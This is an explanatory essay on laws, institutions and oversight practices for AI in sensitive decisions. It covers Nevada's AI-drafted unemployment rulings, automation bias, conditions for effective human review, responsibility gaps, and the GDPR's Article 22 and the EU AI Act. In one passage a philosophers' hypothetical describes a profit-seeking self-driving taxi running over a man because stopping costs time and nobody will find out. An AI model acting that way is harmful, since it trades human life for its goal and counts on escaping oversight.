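# Social Mechanisms for Controlling AI in Sensitive Spheres, and Why Existing Ones Are Considered Insufficient

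## What the demand for human decisions means

Social mechanisms for controlling AI are the laws, institutions, procedures and professional duties that govern how people use AI systems, as opposed to technical features of the systems. They matter most in sensitive spheres such as health, liberty, social security, justice and the use of force, where a decision can end or endanger a life or seriously change its quality. Software already scores, ranks and drafts decisions in these areas. In response, lawmakers and policymakers often require a person to stay involved and answer for the result.

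When a worker in Nevada loses unemployment benefits and appeals, a state employee acting as referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and writes a decision within 30 days. In March 2026 the state's employment department was about to have an AI tool run by Google review the hearing material, check the relevant law and draft the ruling, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. If the draft upholds the refusal and the referee signs it, the worker does not get the benefits.

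Google is the provider, the organisation that builds the system, and the department is the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The tool is decision support, meaning software that recommends or scores while a person formally decides. A ruling issued with no human judgment that could change it would be an automated decision. The referee's power to reject the draft is a form of human oversight, and a ruling that departs from the draft is an override. It is harder to say whether the referee's part also amounts to meaningful human involvement, which requires enough authority, information and time to change the outcome.

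Officials told the newspaper that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it. Human review then adds 10 to 30 minutes, so a simple appeal may take longer with the tool than without it. Any time saved has to come from complicated appeals, where a review of at most half an hour replaces hours of reading. The contract requires that state workers judge 90 per cent of the tool's rulings correct, though the state wants a somewhat higher rate. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said that neither problem remained.

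The department had already given a more favourable account in an award entry, Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), which put the cut in turnaround time at up to 75 per cent. The department was still not using the tool in March 2026, so the figure can hardly describe anything claimants had experienced. But the wish for speed is reasonable, because people waiting for an appeal decision may need the money for rent.

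The philosopher Elena Trufanova (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Responsibility as the Key Issues of the AI Application*, wants social mechanisms that put responsible decisions ahead of "fast-and-simple" ones in sensitive matters. She calls the existing mechanisms "vague and insufficient". She considers a matter sensitive if it is a question of life or death or may seriously affect the quality of a person's life. Examples include human health and well-being, freedom and dignity, social security and environmental issues. Disputes over who owns an AI-generated picture do not qualify, since they are mostly about who gets paid. In sensitive matters she would give AI only an "advisory vote" and leave the final judgment to a human expert, for reasons that concern empathy and who can bear responsibility.

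Trufanova calls existing mechanisms vague and insufficient, which are separate problems. A vague rule leaves a deployer unsure what the human reviewer has to do, but even a clear rule may fail to protect anybody. She makes this criticism in a parenthesis, and the mechanisms she discusses are mostly ethics guidelines, so the criticism needs to be tested against statutes and practice.

Trufanova's criterion also leaves room for argument about what counts as serious. Colorado's act of May 2026, summarized in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), instead lists the kinds of decisions it covers: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. An unemployment appeal meets both tests. Criminal sentencing and the use of force are not on Colorado's list, although they meet Trufanova's criterion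 more clearly than anything that is.

### Degrees of human involvement

Policy documents usually sort human involvement into three degrees. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2020) defines a human in the loop as someone who can intervene in every decision cycle of a system. A human on the loop can intervene during the design cycle and monitors the system in operation. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

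These definitions are imprecise. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends "on the loop" for low risk, "in the loop" for medium or high risk, and "in command" where people must keep ultimate authority. Its example of "in command" is a researcher in a clinical trial who approves, modifies or rejects a system's predictions of safety risks. Its example of "in the loop" is a researcher who reviews a system's choice of trial participants. It is hard to see how these two roles differ.

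*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a cleaner distinction, based on what happens when the person does nothing. If no decision results, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person is a "switch", able to stop or change a process that runs by itself, and is on the loop. The Nevada referee is a gate. If each draft instead took effect after two days unless a referee objected, the same person, with the same software and the same file, would be a switch, and a bad ruling could take effect because the referee was too busy to object in time.

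Someone on the loop can also act at different times. A supervisor who watches live can stop a decision before it takes effect, while one who reads the logs at the end of the week can only improve later decisions. A third option is to set limits in advance, and some systems allow little else. A car's emergency braking, for example, happens too fast for anyone to correct, so people control it by adjusting beforehand when the brakes will trigger.

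Being in command means having the power to decide whether and how anyone may use a system. Nevada's department exercised that power when it dropped a separate plan to use AI for invoices after concluding that the project was not delivering what it had promised. This kind of control is institutional oversight, as opposed to the review of single outputs.

Putting a human in the loop does not necessarily meet Trufanova's demand. Under Baum and Laux's distinction, a mandatory sign-off counts as in the loop however routine it is, but Trufanova expressly rejects decisions that the AI makes and a person routinely approves. A deployer can therefore comply fully with a law requiring a human in the loop and still not meet the demand. Baum and Laux likewise hold that the right position in the process does not by itself make oversight effective.

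Routine approval also reduces the difference between decision support and an automated decision. If a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process works much as it would with no reviewer. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, calls this "quasi-automation" in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It advises deployers to treat a system as if it were operating on its own when staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations, though it does not claim that every recommendation system makes automated decisions.

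The habit behind quasi-automation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. This bias need not come from laziness. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) explains that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, "learned carelessness" may follow. Nevada state senator Skip Daly described the same worry: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Improving the software can therefore make its reviewers less watchful.

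Some people err in the other direction, overriding correct outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. A high override rate therefore proves little until someone checks which overrides were correct.

### Kinds of social mechanism

A human reviewer is only one safeguard a social mechanism can provide, and a single law often combines several. According to the law firm Hunton's *California Expands Workplace AI Regulation*, California's SB 947 forbids employers to discipline or dismiss anyone solely on the output of an automated system. It also requires an employer who relies primarily on such an output to have a human reviewer corroborate it with other relevant information, and to drop the output if the reviewer cannot.

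| Kind of mechanism | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual right | Gives the affected person something to claim | From January 2027 people in Colorado may request meaningful human review after an adverse decision |
| Duty on deployers | Tells the organisation using a system what it must do | The EU's AI Act provides for an impact assessment, a written examination of possible harm to people's rights, before certain high-risk systems go into use |
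| Prior approval | Makes use depend on someone's consent beforehand | Nevada officials approved the Google contract in August 2024, with the 90 per cent condition in it |
| Prohibition | Rules out a use altogether | From July 2027 California employers may not dismiss a worker solely on an automated output |
| Professional duty | Binds the person who exercises judgment | A physician checks an AI reading of a retinal scan against the patient's reports and a physical examination, as Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend |
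| Liability | Settles who pays or takes the blame after harm | Colorado's act allocates fault between developers and deployers in discrimination suits |
| Public scrutiny | Exposes a system to questions from outside | Nevada legislators challenged the appeals tool over consent, transparency and security |

The mechanisms differ in who has to act and when. Prior approval and prohibition can work before anyone is harmed. A right to review applies only after an adverse decision and helps only those who know about it and ask. Liability comes later still and depends on someone being able to show what went wrong.

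A right to human review can be less definite than its name suggests. Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* explains that under Colorado's act, the reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. Yet the act requires this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Draft rules of August 2026 added a 45-day limit and kept the qualification. A rejected job applicant cannot tell from that phrase whether a review is due, which is roughly what Trufanova's word "vague" means in practice.

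### Four conditions for effective oversight

Any rule that relies on a human reviewer needs an account of what makes the review worthwhile. Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, base theirs on the purpose of review, which they take to be reducing risk. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

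The first is causal power, which means the reviewer must be able to intervene and make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power the reviewer needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while a committee that gets software advice on university applications may need only the ability to disregard it. The reviewer has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button is broken or the office ignores the reviewer's decisions.

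Epistemic access means knowing enough about a situation, though not everything, to recognize a risk and the action that would avert it. A referee who has heard the witnesses already has much of this knowledge, while a reviewer who sees only the software's summary relies on the software for the facts needed to check it.

Self-control is the freedom to choose any available course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a monitoring job so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention. The EDPS calls this condition agency and points out that operators can use their power to override the system only if they do not fear consequences at work.

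Finally, the reviewer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. Reviewers can fail here through malice, as when a racist supervisor of an admissions system marks down applicants of colour, but conflicting roles are probably a more common cause. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must correct unfairness in a hiring tool and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if correcting the unfairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper. A benefits referee whose office prides itself on beating timeliness targets faces a milder version of this conflict.

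The four conditions can be used to judge a statute, an experiment or a failed system by asking which of them the person who approved the decision met. Effectiveness comes in degrees, however, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough in a given setting. It is therefore easier to show that a condition was missing than that a review was adequate.

It also helps establish who answers for the result. Sterz and colleagues argue that meeting the first three conditions amounts to being morally responsible for an outcome, that is, being able to affect it, knowing enough about it and being free to act. So an organisation cannot make a reviewer morally responsible just by requiring a signature. If the reviewer had no time to read the file, the signature does little more than provide someone to blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić use the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after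 the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility may fall differently, because its definitions vary between areas of law.

If both the reviewer and the deployer had the power, knowledge and freedom to prevent a harm, both are responsible for it. Trufanova likewise accepts that developers, experts and those in power may share responsibility, provided that someone remains responsible. Nevada DETR states that its referees keep full authority and accountability for the final decision in every case. But the department, not the referees, chose the tool and agreed to a contract that tolerates one wrong draft in ten. By this reasoning, the department shares responsibility for the wrong drafts that referees sign.

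## Arguments for and against leaving the decision to a person

Sterz and colleagues' four conditions describe what a reviewer needs, but they don't explain why the reviewer should be human. If a second program could check the first faster and catch more of its errors, a benefits department would need another reason to keep paying human reviewers. Philosophers and lawyers have looked for that reason in responsibility, in one person's understanding of another, and in the position of the person who judges.

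### Who can answer for a decision

Trufanova starts from responsibility. Her argument has three premises:

1. Someone must be responsible for any decision that may end a life or seriously change its quality.
2. Only a subject, meaning a being that acts on its own reasoning and free will, can be responsible for anything.
3. An AI system is not a subject, however fluent its language.

She concludes that a person has to make such decisions, with AI as an adviser, because otherwise people will treat a harmful mistake as a malfunction that nobody is responsible for. In one of her examples, a bank refuses a loan because its model rejected the application, and the applicant has no one to blame.

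Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that an AI system can deserve blame. They imagine a self-driving taxi, whose main goal is profit, that runs over a man lying in a dark lane because stopping would take time and nobody will find out. We would call a human driver ruthless for doing this, and they argue that the taxi lacks good will in much the same sense. But they accept that this kind of blame does not make the taxi fit for punishment or oblige it to justify itself. Even if they are right, blaming the software would be of little use to a refused loan applicant, who wants an explanation and perhaps a correction.

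Pope Leo XIV sides with Trufanova. On 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that legal personhood for AI risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Catholic World News reported his remarks in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*.

Trufanova's premises show that some person must be responsible for the decision, but not that a person must make it. A dog's owner is responsible for its bites without having chosen them, and a bank could be responsible for its model's refusals in the same way. To rule this out, she needs the further premise that people cannot be responsible for what a machine decides.

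One argument for leaving the decision to a person comes from the literature on the "responsibility gap". The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which deals with machines that go on learning in use, and Robert Sparrow later raised the same worry about autonomous weapons. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* sets out the reasoning. People can be responsible for what an AI does only if they can sufficiently control and predict it. Systems that learn and adjust themselves are very hard, and sometimes impossible, to control and predict, so no suitable person is responsible for some of the harm they cause. Matthias thought that society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

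The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), denies that responsibility always requires control. In an example he borrows from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not at fault, but it would be callous of him to treat the death as nothing to do with him. The parents may demand that he explain what happened and what care he took. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who causes a harm they had an obligation to guard against, even if they did everything the obligation required. When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, the software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and user may all have played a part, so many people may be answerable rather than none.

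Kiener admits that most philosophers do not recognise this form of responsibility and that his argument for it is not conclusive. He also acknowledges that an abundance of responsibility is hard to handle in practice. Each of the five groups can say that the other four are responsible, and Trufanova quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's warning that "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility".

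*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) dismisses the responsibility gap as a "mirage", on the grounds that AI cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with the designers, deployers and operators. But the worry was that people cannot foresee what the system will do, and its inability to feel guilt does not help them foresee it. A better reply is that the deployer usually knew about this unpredictability when it chose the system. A bank that cannot predict its model's refusals could have waited, tested more or bought something simpler. For most office decisions, this reply closes the gap by making the organisation responsible, which gives no reason to assign a person to every file.

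Having a person sign off on every case may still leave decisions unexplained. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* distinguishes a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves the blame, from a gap in accountability, where nobody can trace or explain what happened. If a loan officer signs a refusal without knowing why the model scored the applicant low, the applicant can blame the officer but still has no explanation.

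### What a loss means to the person who suffers it

Trufanova also argues that a good decision about someone's life requires understanding what the possible outcomes would mean to that person. Only someone who knows from experience what it is like to be human can understand this, she concludes, so a person should make the final judgment. She adds that fear of doing harm and remorse afterwards may motivate people to avoid mistakes, while an AI system does not care whether it is wrong.

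In her example, a patient has an infection that threatens to cause fatal sepsis. An AI assistant calculates a 90 per cent chance of saving the patient by amputating the whole leg. Amputating only the toes has worse odds and may lead to complications and a second operation. A human surgeon might still amputate only the toes, realising how much the patient would lose with the leg.

Trufanova gives only the 90 per cent survival rate for amputating the leg at once, so the other figures here are assumptions. Suppose that removing the toes cures the infection in 60 per cent of cases. In another 25 per cent the infection spreads and the surgeon has to amputate the leg, and in 15 per cent the patient dies. Survival is then 85 per cent rather than 90, so a system that counts only survival will recommend amputating the leg at once.

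If death has a value of 0, survival with most of the foot a value of 1, and survival without the leg a value *v* between them, then amputating the leg is worth 0.90*v* on average and amputating the toes is worth 0.60 + 0.25*v*. Amputating the toes is the better choice whenever *v* is below 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92. A patient with exactly that value of *v* would accept a risk of death of up to 8 per cent to avoid the certain loss of the leg.

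| Value of life without the leg | Take the leg | Take the toes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Leg |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.84 | Leg |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 | Toes |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.75 | Toes |

The surgeon and the system can assign the same probabilities and still recommend different operations, because the system has in effect set *v* at 1. The probabilities also matter. If amputating the toes worked in only 40 per cent of cases, and led to a second amputation in 30 per cent and death in 30 per cent, it would be the better choice only if *v* were below about 0.67. Empathy does not help the surgeon estimate these probabilities, and the system may well estimate them better.

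The objection, as the example states it, would not apply to a system that took *v* from the patient. Such a system might even do better than the surgeon, who can only guess how much this patient minds losing a leg and may base that guess on how much a surgeon would mind. A roofer and a retired bookkeeper could reasonably choose different operations. The example therefore supports leaving the decision to the patient at least as much as leaving it to a human expert.

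The objection still holds in part, because a feverish patient may be unable to state a value, or may have no settled view until someone has talked through what life with a prosthesis is like. The scale also leaves out anything nobody thought to ask about, such as a patient's terror of a second operation, which a surgeon who has sat by the bed might notice.

The values are also harder to supply outside medicine. The defendant, the victim and the public all have a stake in a sentencing decision, and no single person's preferences settle how much a year in prison should count against a lower risk of another burglary. Someone has to choose the weights, and if the choice is built into software, the people who wrote or bought it have made a moral decision for every defendant.

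### Judges who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the American law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, whoever judges should be someone who could be in the place of the judged, regardless of how well anyone decides. An AI judge can never stand trial or go to prison, so in their view it should not judge people who can. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members remain subject to the law they apply. They see a juror who recognizes that he or she could have been the defendant as taking part in self-rule.

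It is unclear how much exposure this requires. If it is enough that the law could in principle apply to the judge, almost any citizen qualifies, including people with no idea what the defendant's life is like. If the judge must be at some real risk of changing places with the person being judged, many human judges fail too, since a judge with a secure salary may never need unemployment benefits and few judges expect to face a burglary charge.

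*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) argues that role reversal matters because it serves further goals, which a system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. If the goal is to restrain harsh punishment, for example, a legislature could lower maximum sentences. This answer works less well if the goal is self-rule, because the judge would still not be a fellow citizen.

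In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that a humane legal system needs mercy, which nobody can automate even in principle. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, had already objected that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because it is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. But a defendant with no right to mercy could still have a right to face someone able to grant it. Software could shorten sentences for listed reasons or at random, but neither would be mercy.

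The argument fits criminal trials well, and perhaps other decisions in which the state judges a citizen's conduct. It has no obvious bearing on medical diagnosis, because nobody expects radiologists to be at risk of the same diseases as their patients.

### The case against a right to a human decision

Huq examines each reason for such a right and finds that none justifies it in general. He considers only decisions that states make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on bail and welfare. He argues that machine-learning tools will often make fewer mistakes than people in these areas. He cites an estimate by the criminologist Richard Berk and colleagues that if a forecasting tool, rather than judges, decided whether to release defendants in domestic violence cases, the share of repeat offenders could fall from 20 to 10 per cent. Preferring human judgment can also hurt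 people outside the courts. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, dropped a tool that had been very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose which pipes to check found defective ones at a far lower rate.

Huq also doubts that human decisions show more respect than automated ones. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, an official may judge a person in minutes. The person has to reveal private failings to a powerful stranger, who may be prejudiced or simply dislike them. Some people would rather deal with a machine that does not judge them. Huq suggests that an automated interface could spare welfare claimants some of the stigma, though he presents this as a possibility, not a finding.

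Adding a person to check the machine can also make matters worse, because the reviewer may undo correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Huq calls this "undue process", a phrase he takes from the law professor Adam Samaha. His main example is American federal sentencing. Judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple formula until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Differences between judges then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some jurisdictions. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

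This example is stronger evidence against human discretion than for AI. People wrote the guidelines, and a court can read and criticise a written formula in a way it cannot with many machine-learning models. Huq himself points out that a disparity does not prove a flaw until someone says what punishment is for. Still, anyone who wants a human judge because humans see the individual case has to accept that different judges see the same case differently, so a defendant's sentence may depend on which judge hears it.

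Human review also costs money and takes time. Huq quotes the American judge Henry Friendly, who observed that every procedural safeguard uses limited resources and that at some point the cost substantially outweighs the benefit. A claimant who is behind on rent can be worse off with a correct decision in four months than with a slightly less reliable one tomorrow.

The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story he takes from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check flagged Taylor in error, and she lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The mistake came out only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that the law should consider the whole mix of wrongful decisions, human and machine, rather than one person's case. This is a weak answer to Taylor. She needed someone with access to her file to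 hear that it was wrong, which does not require a human to judge her from scratch. Even a tool with an excellent average record can keep refusing her as long as nobody with that access hears about the error.

Huq is closer to Trufanova than the title of his article suggests. He thinks that machines are unfit for decisions with an ethical element, now and for the foreseeable future, and most decisions in sensitive spheres have one. Predicting how likely a defendant is to reoffend, for example, leaves open the moral question of how much risk justifies locking someone up before trial. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object on these grounds to arguments from human failings. Decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations, so pointing out that humans make them badly is not enough.

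Where machines are suitable, Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards. He leaves the details for later work. The person affected by the decision could hardly tell whether a tool met this test, so somebody with access to the data and the error rates would have to check it for them.

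Six years later, Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reexamines the aims of the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". His remedy differs from Huq's. He wants the law to protect human agency by involving people not only inside the loop but also before, after and above it, in framing automated decisions and contesting them.

### What changes if AI becomes more accurate

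Trufanova also defends human judgment on the practical ground that AI is reliable only in narrow tasks. She would trust it to search large amounts of data but not to supply facts or do deep theoretical work. She cites the logician Vladimir Shalack, who argued in 2024 that language models associate words without grasping logical relations between concepts. She also cites the payments company Klarna, which replaced staff with chatbots and then rehired people when customers complained.

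The part about theoretical work is out of date because AI systems have solved open mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for years.

But AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence that it can make good decisions about people. A program can check immediately whether each step of a proof is valid. No such program exists for a benefits ruling, where a missed document or a misread letter may be discovered months later or never. Language models also tend to favour their own output when they grade work, which counts against any plan to have AI review AI. Trufanova's premise is therefore false as a general claim about what AI can do, but it is a reasonable caution about work that nobody can check easily.

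The case for leaving decisions to a person may not stay reasonable for long if it rests on AI's mistakes, because it weakens as models improve. Suppose software wrongly decides 400 of 10,000 benefit appeals and referees wrongly decide 700. Keeping the referees then means 300 more wrong rulings, and anyone who favors keeping them has to explain what those claimants get in return.

The argument from role reversal would still apply if machines became better than people in every measurable way, as Henderson and Brennan-Marquez expressly hold. Many people might accept some extra errors to have a jury in a murder trial, though probably not to have a person decide their parking appeal. The argument from responsibility would also still apply, but an organisation can satisfy it by taking responsibility for its software. The argument from understanding holds only where the person affected cannot put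 the relevant values into words, or where people disagree about whose values should count. Someone like Catherine Taylor will need a way to correct the record however accurate the system is on average, although a machine might eventually be able to handle her objection too.

### When the person is there to take the blame

All of these arguments assume that the named person actually makes the decision. If not, that person may be only a "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

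This is a serious problem for the argument from responsibility, because an organisation can appear to satisfy it by naming the person with the least say over the tool, the contract and the time limit. Trufanova could rightly answer that she has already ruled out routine approval. But the referee would then need enough time and knowledge to decide independently, and much of the speed that made the software attractive would be lost.

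Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop". It suits a remote-controlled robot, where signals travel from the sensors to a controller and instructions travel back. A decision about a loan or a benefit usually has no such loop, because the information comes from many places and the decision goes out to the applicant. The phrase therefore does not specify what the person sees, when they can step in or whether doing so makes any difference. "Humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, means using such language to make a system look as good as possible.

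The scholar Ben Green argues that policies of human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". One proposed test is to ask what effect the human is supposed to have and whether anyone has evidence of it. This is fair to organisations whose reviewers do change outcomes, since they can show it. Other organisations have a reason to stay vague about what their reviewers do. Wilson and colleagues point out that some legal protections apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company can avoid them by saying that a person was involved.

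## What European and British law requires and leaves out

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, provides most of the protections that a company can avoid by naming a human reviewer. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules about reviewers and the organisations that employ them, but most of these do not apply yet. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with its own rules.

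A hypothetical case helps to compare these laws. Software at a benefits office scores every claim for the risk of error or fraud, and it gives a high score to a family receiving housing benefit. An official opens the file, looks at the score and presses "confirm" after twenty seconds, and the family's payments stop. At that pace, one official could decide 180 claims an hour.

### The word "solely"

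Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Withdrawing someone's housing benefit has such an effect. The article allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

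The benefits office would argue that Article 22 does not apply because an official made this decision. But in joint guidelines of 2018, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Amsterdam's court of appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case where Uber argued that its staff had reviewed decisions to remove drivers from its app on suspicion of fraud. The court found the review little more than symbolic and applied Article 22. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine on Uber.

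The twenty-second confirmation would probably fail this test if the official saw only the score. But neither the GDPR nor the guidelines set a minimum review time, and the office could point out that the official was trained and could have opened the full file with one click. The GDPR requires the office to show that it complied, which helps the family once a regulator or court takes up the case. But somebody must first suspect that the review took only twenty seconds, and they are unlikely to learn this from the letter ending the benefit.

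If Article 22 applies, the office needs one of its exceptions. The family has no contract with the office, and nobody would freely consent to losing their rent money because of a risk score, so the office needs a law that authorises the automated decision. Germany's code of social administration, for example, allows fully automated decisions unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. A suspicion of fraud would presumably be such a reason.

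The express right to human intervention in Article 22 covers only the contract and consent exceptions. When a law authorises the automated decision, that law must include "suitable measures" to protect people. The GDPR's preamble lists human intervention among the safeguards people should have, but it guides interpretation and does not create rights by itself. Someone refused a loan therefore has a clearer right to human intervention under European law than a family whose benefit the state has stopped, although the family can usually appeal under national law.

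### Scores that someone else relies on

The word "solely" also created a problem when one organisation produced a score and another used it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving such a score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

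In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant would lack protection, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

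The ruling focuses on how much a score affects decisions in practice, which matters more to the family than whether an official pressed a button. If officials confirm 99 of every 100 high scores, the office is in much the same position as SCHUFA's customers, though all 99 confirmations might be correct. A rate of 70 in 100 would be harder to judge, because the Court did not say how much reliance counts as strong. The ruling concerned contracts, so applying it to benefits requires an argument by analogy. That argument looks sound, since a benefits office could exploit the same gap by buying its scores from a contractor.

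A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* of February 2025, dealt with what people may learn about such a score. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula does not meet this requirement. The Court suggested that telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

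This kind of explanation could help the family a great deal. Suppose the office had to write, "Your score was high because our records show three addresses in a year. With one address, it would have been below the threshold." The family might see that two of the addresses belonged to a cousin with the same name, and could then correct the record without understanding anything else about the software.

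But the GDPR guarantees this explanation only for automated decisions as defined in Article 22. If the official spends twenty minutes on the file and really weighs the evidence, the family may lose the right to learn how the software reached its score, even though the score influenced the result. They keep the general right to see their personal data, which might reveal the wrong addresses but would not show why they mattered to the score.

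### What the AI Act expects of a reviewer

The AI Act avoids this problem because its main duties depend on a system's purpose, not on whether a human takes part in the decision. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or revoke them. The family's case is covered if the software counts as AI. Software that calculates a score entirely from rules staff wrote by hand might not count.

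Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. A program that sorts incoming letters by subject is an easy example. A program that summarises the family's file for the official is harder to classify, because leaving out one letter could decide the case. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates aspects of a person such as their reliability or economic situation. A fraud score does this, so it remains high-risk.

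The provider makes this classification itself, but must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission wanted to abolish the registration duty for exempted systems, but the law firm Cooley reports that legislators kept it in a simplified form. Without registration, outsiders would have had little chance of learning which systems companies had exempted.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

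- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 covers the deployer, here the benefits office. It has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell people that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. The logs may matter to the family because they could show how quickly the official pressed "confirm".

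Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight show how far these articles go:

| Condition | What Articles 14 and 26 require | The official in the family's case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ability to override the output, and authority to do so | Can press "reject" |
| Epistemic access | Competence, training and a system that people can understand | Knows the software but has not read the file |
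| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias, and "necessary support" | Has 180 claims to get through in an hour |
| Fitting intentions | No express requirement | May have a target for stopping payments |

The official could therefore rubber-stamp every score and still satisfy Article 14, because the article covers what a system's design *enables* an overseer to do. A provider can build a good "reject" button but cannot control how many cases the office assigns to the official. Article 26 is more relevant, and a regulator could reasonably argue that an official with twenty seconds per family lacks the necessary support. But the article does not mention time or workload, so the office could argue the opposite.

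The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control if two checks would be disproportionate. Even with the waiver, the rule is much clearer than "effective oversight". It shows that legislators can write concrete rules for reviewers, though no comparable rule covers stopping a family's benefit.

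### Assessment before use and explanation afterwards

Under Article 27, certain deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They have to describe who may suffer harm, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The duty falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It therefore covers the benefits office but not an ordinary private employer that uses AI to choose whom to dismiss.

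The office must notify the authority that supervises AI products of the results, but it does not need that authority's approval, and the article does not require it to consult any families. The office could record that officials will have twenty seconds per claim, list the likely harms and go ahead. The GDPR separately requires a data protection impact assessment for much high-risk processing, including by private employers, so some organisations outside Article 27's narrow reach must still carry out an assessment.

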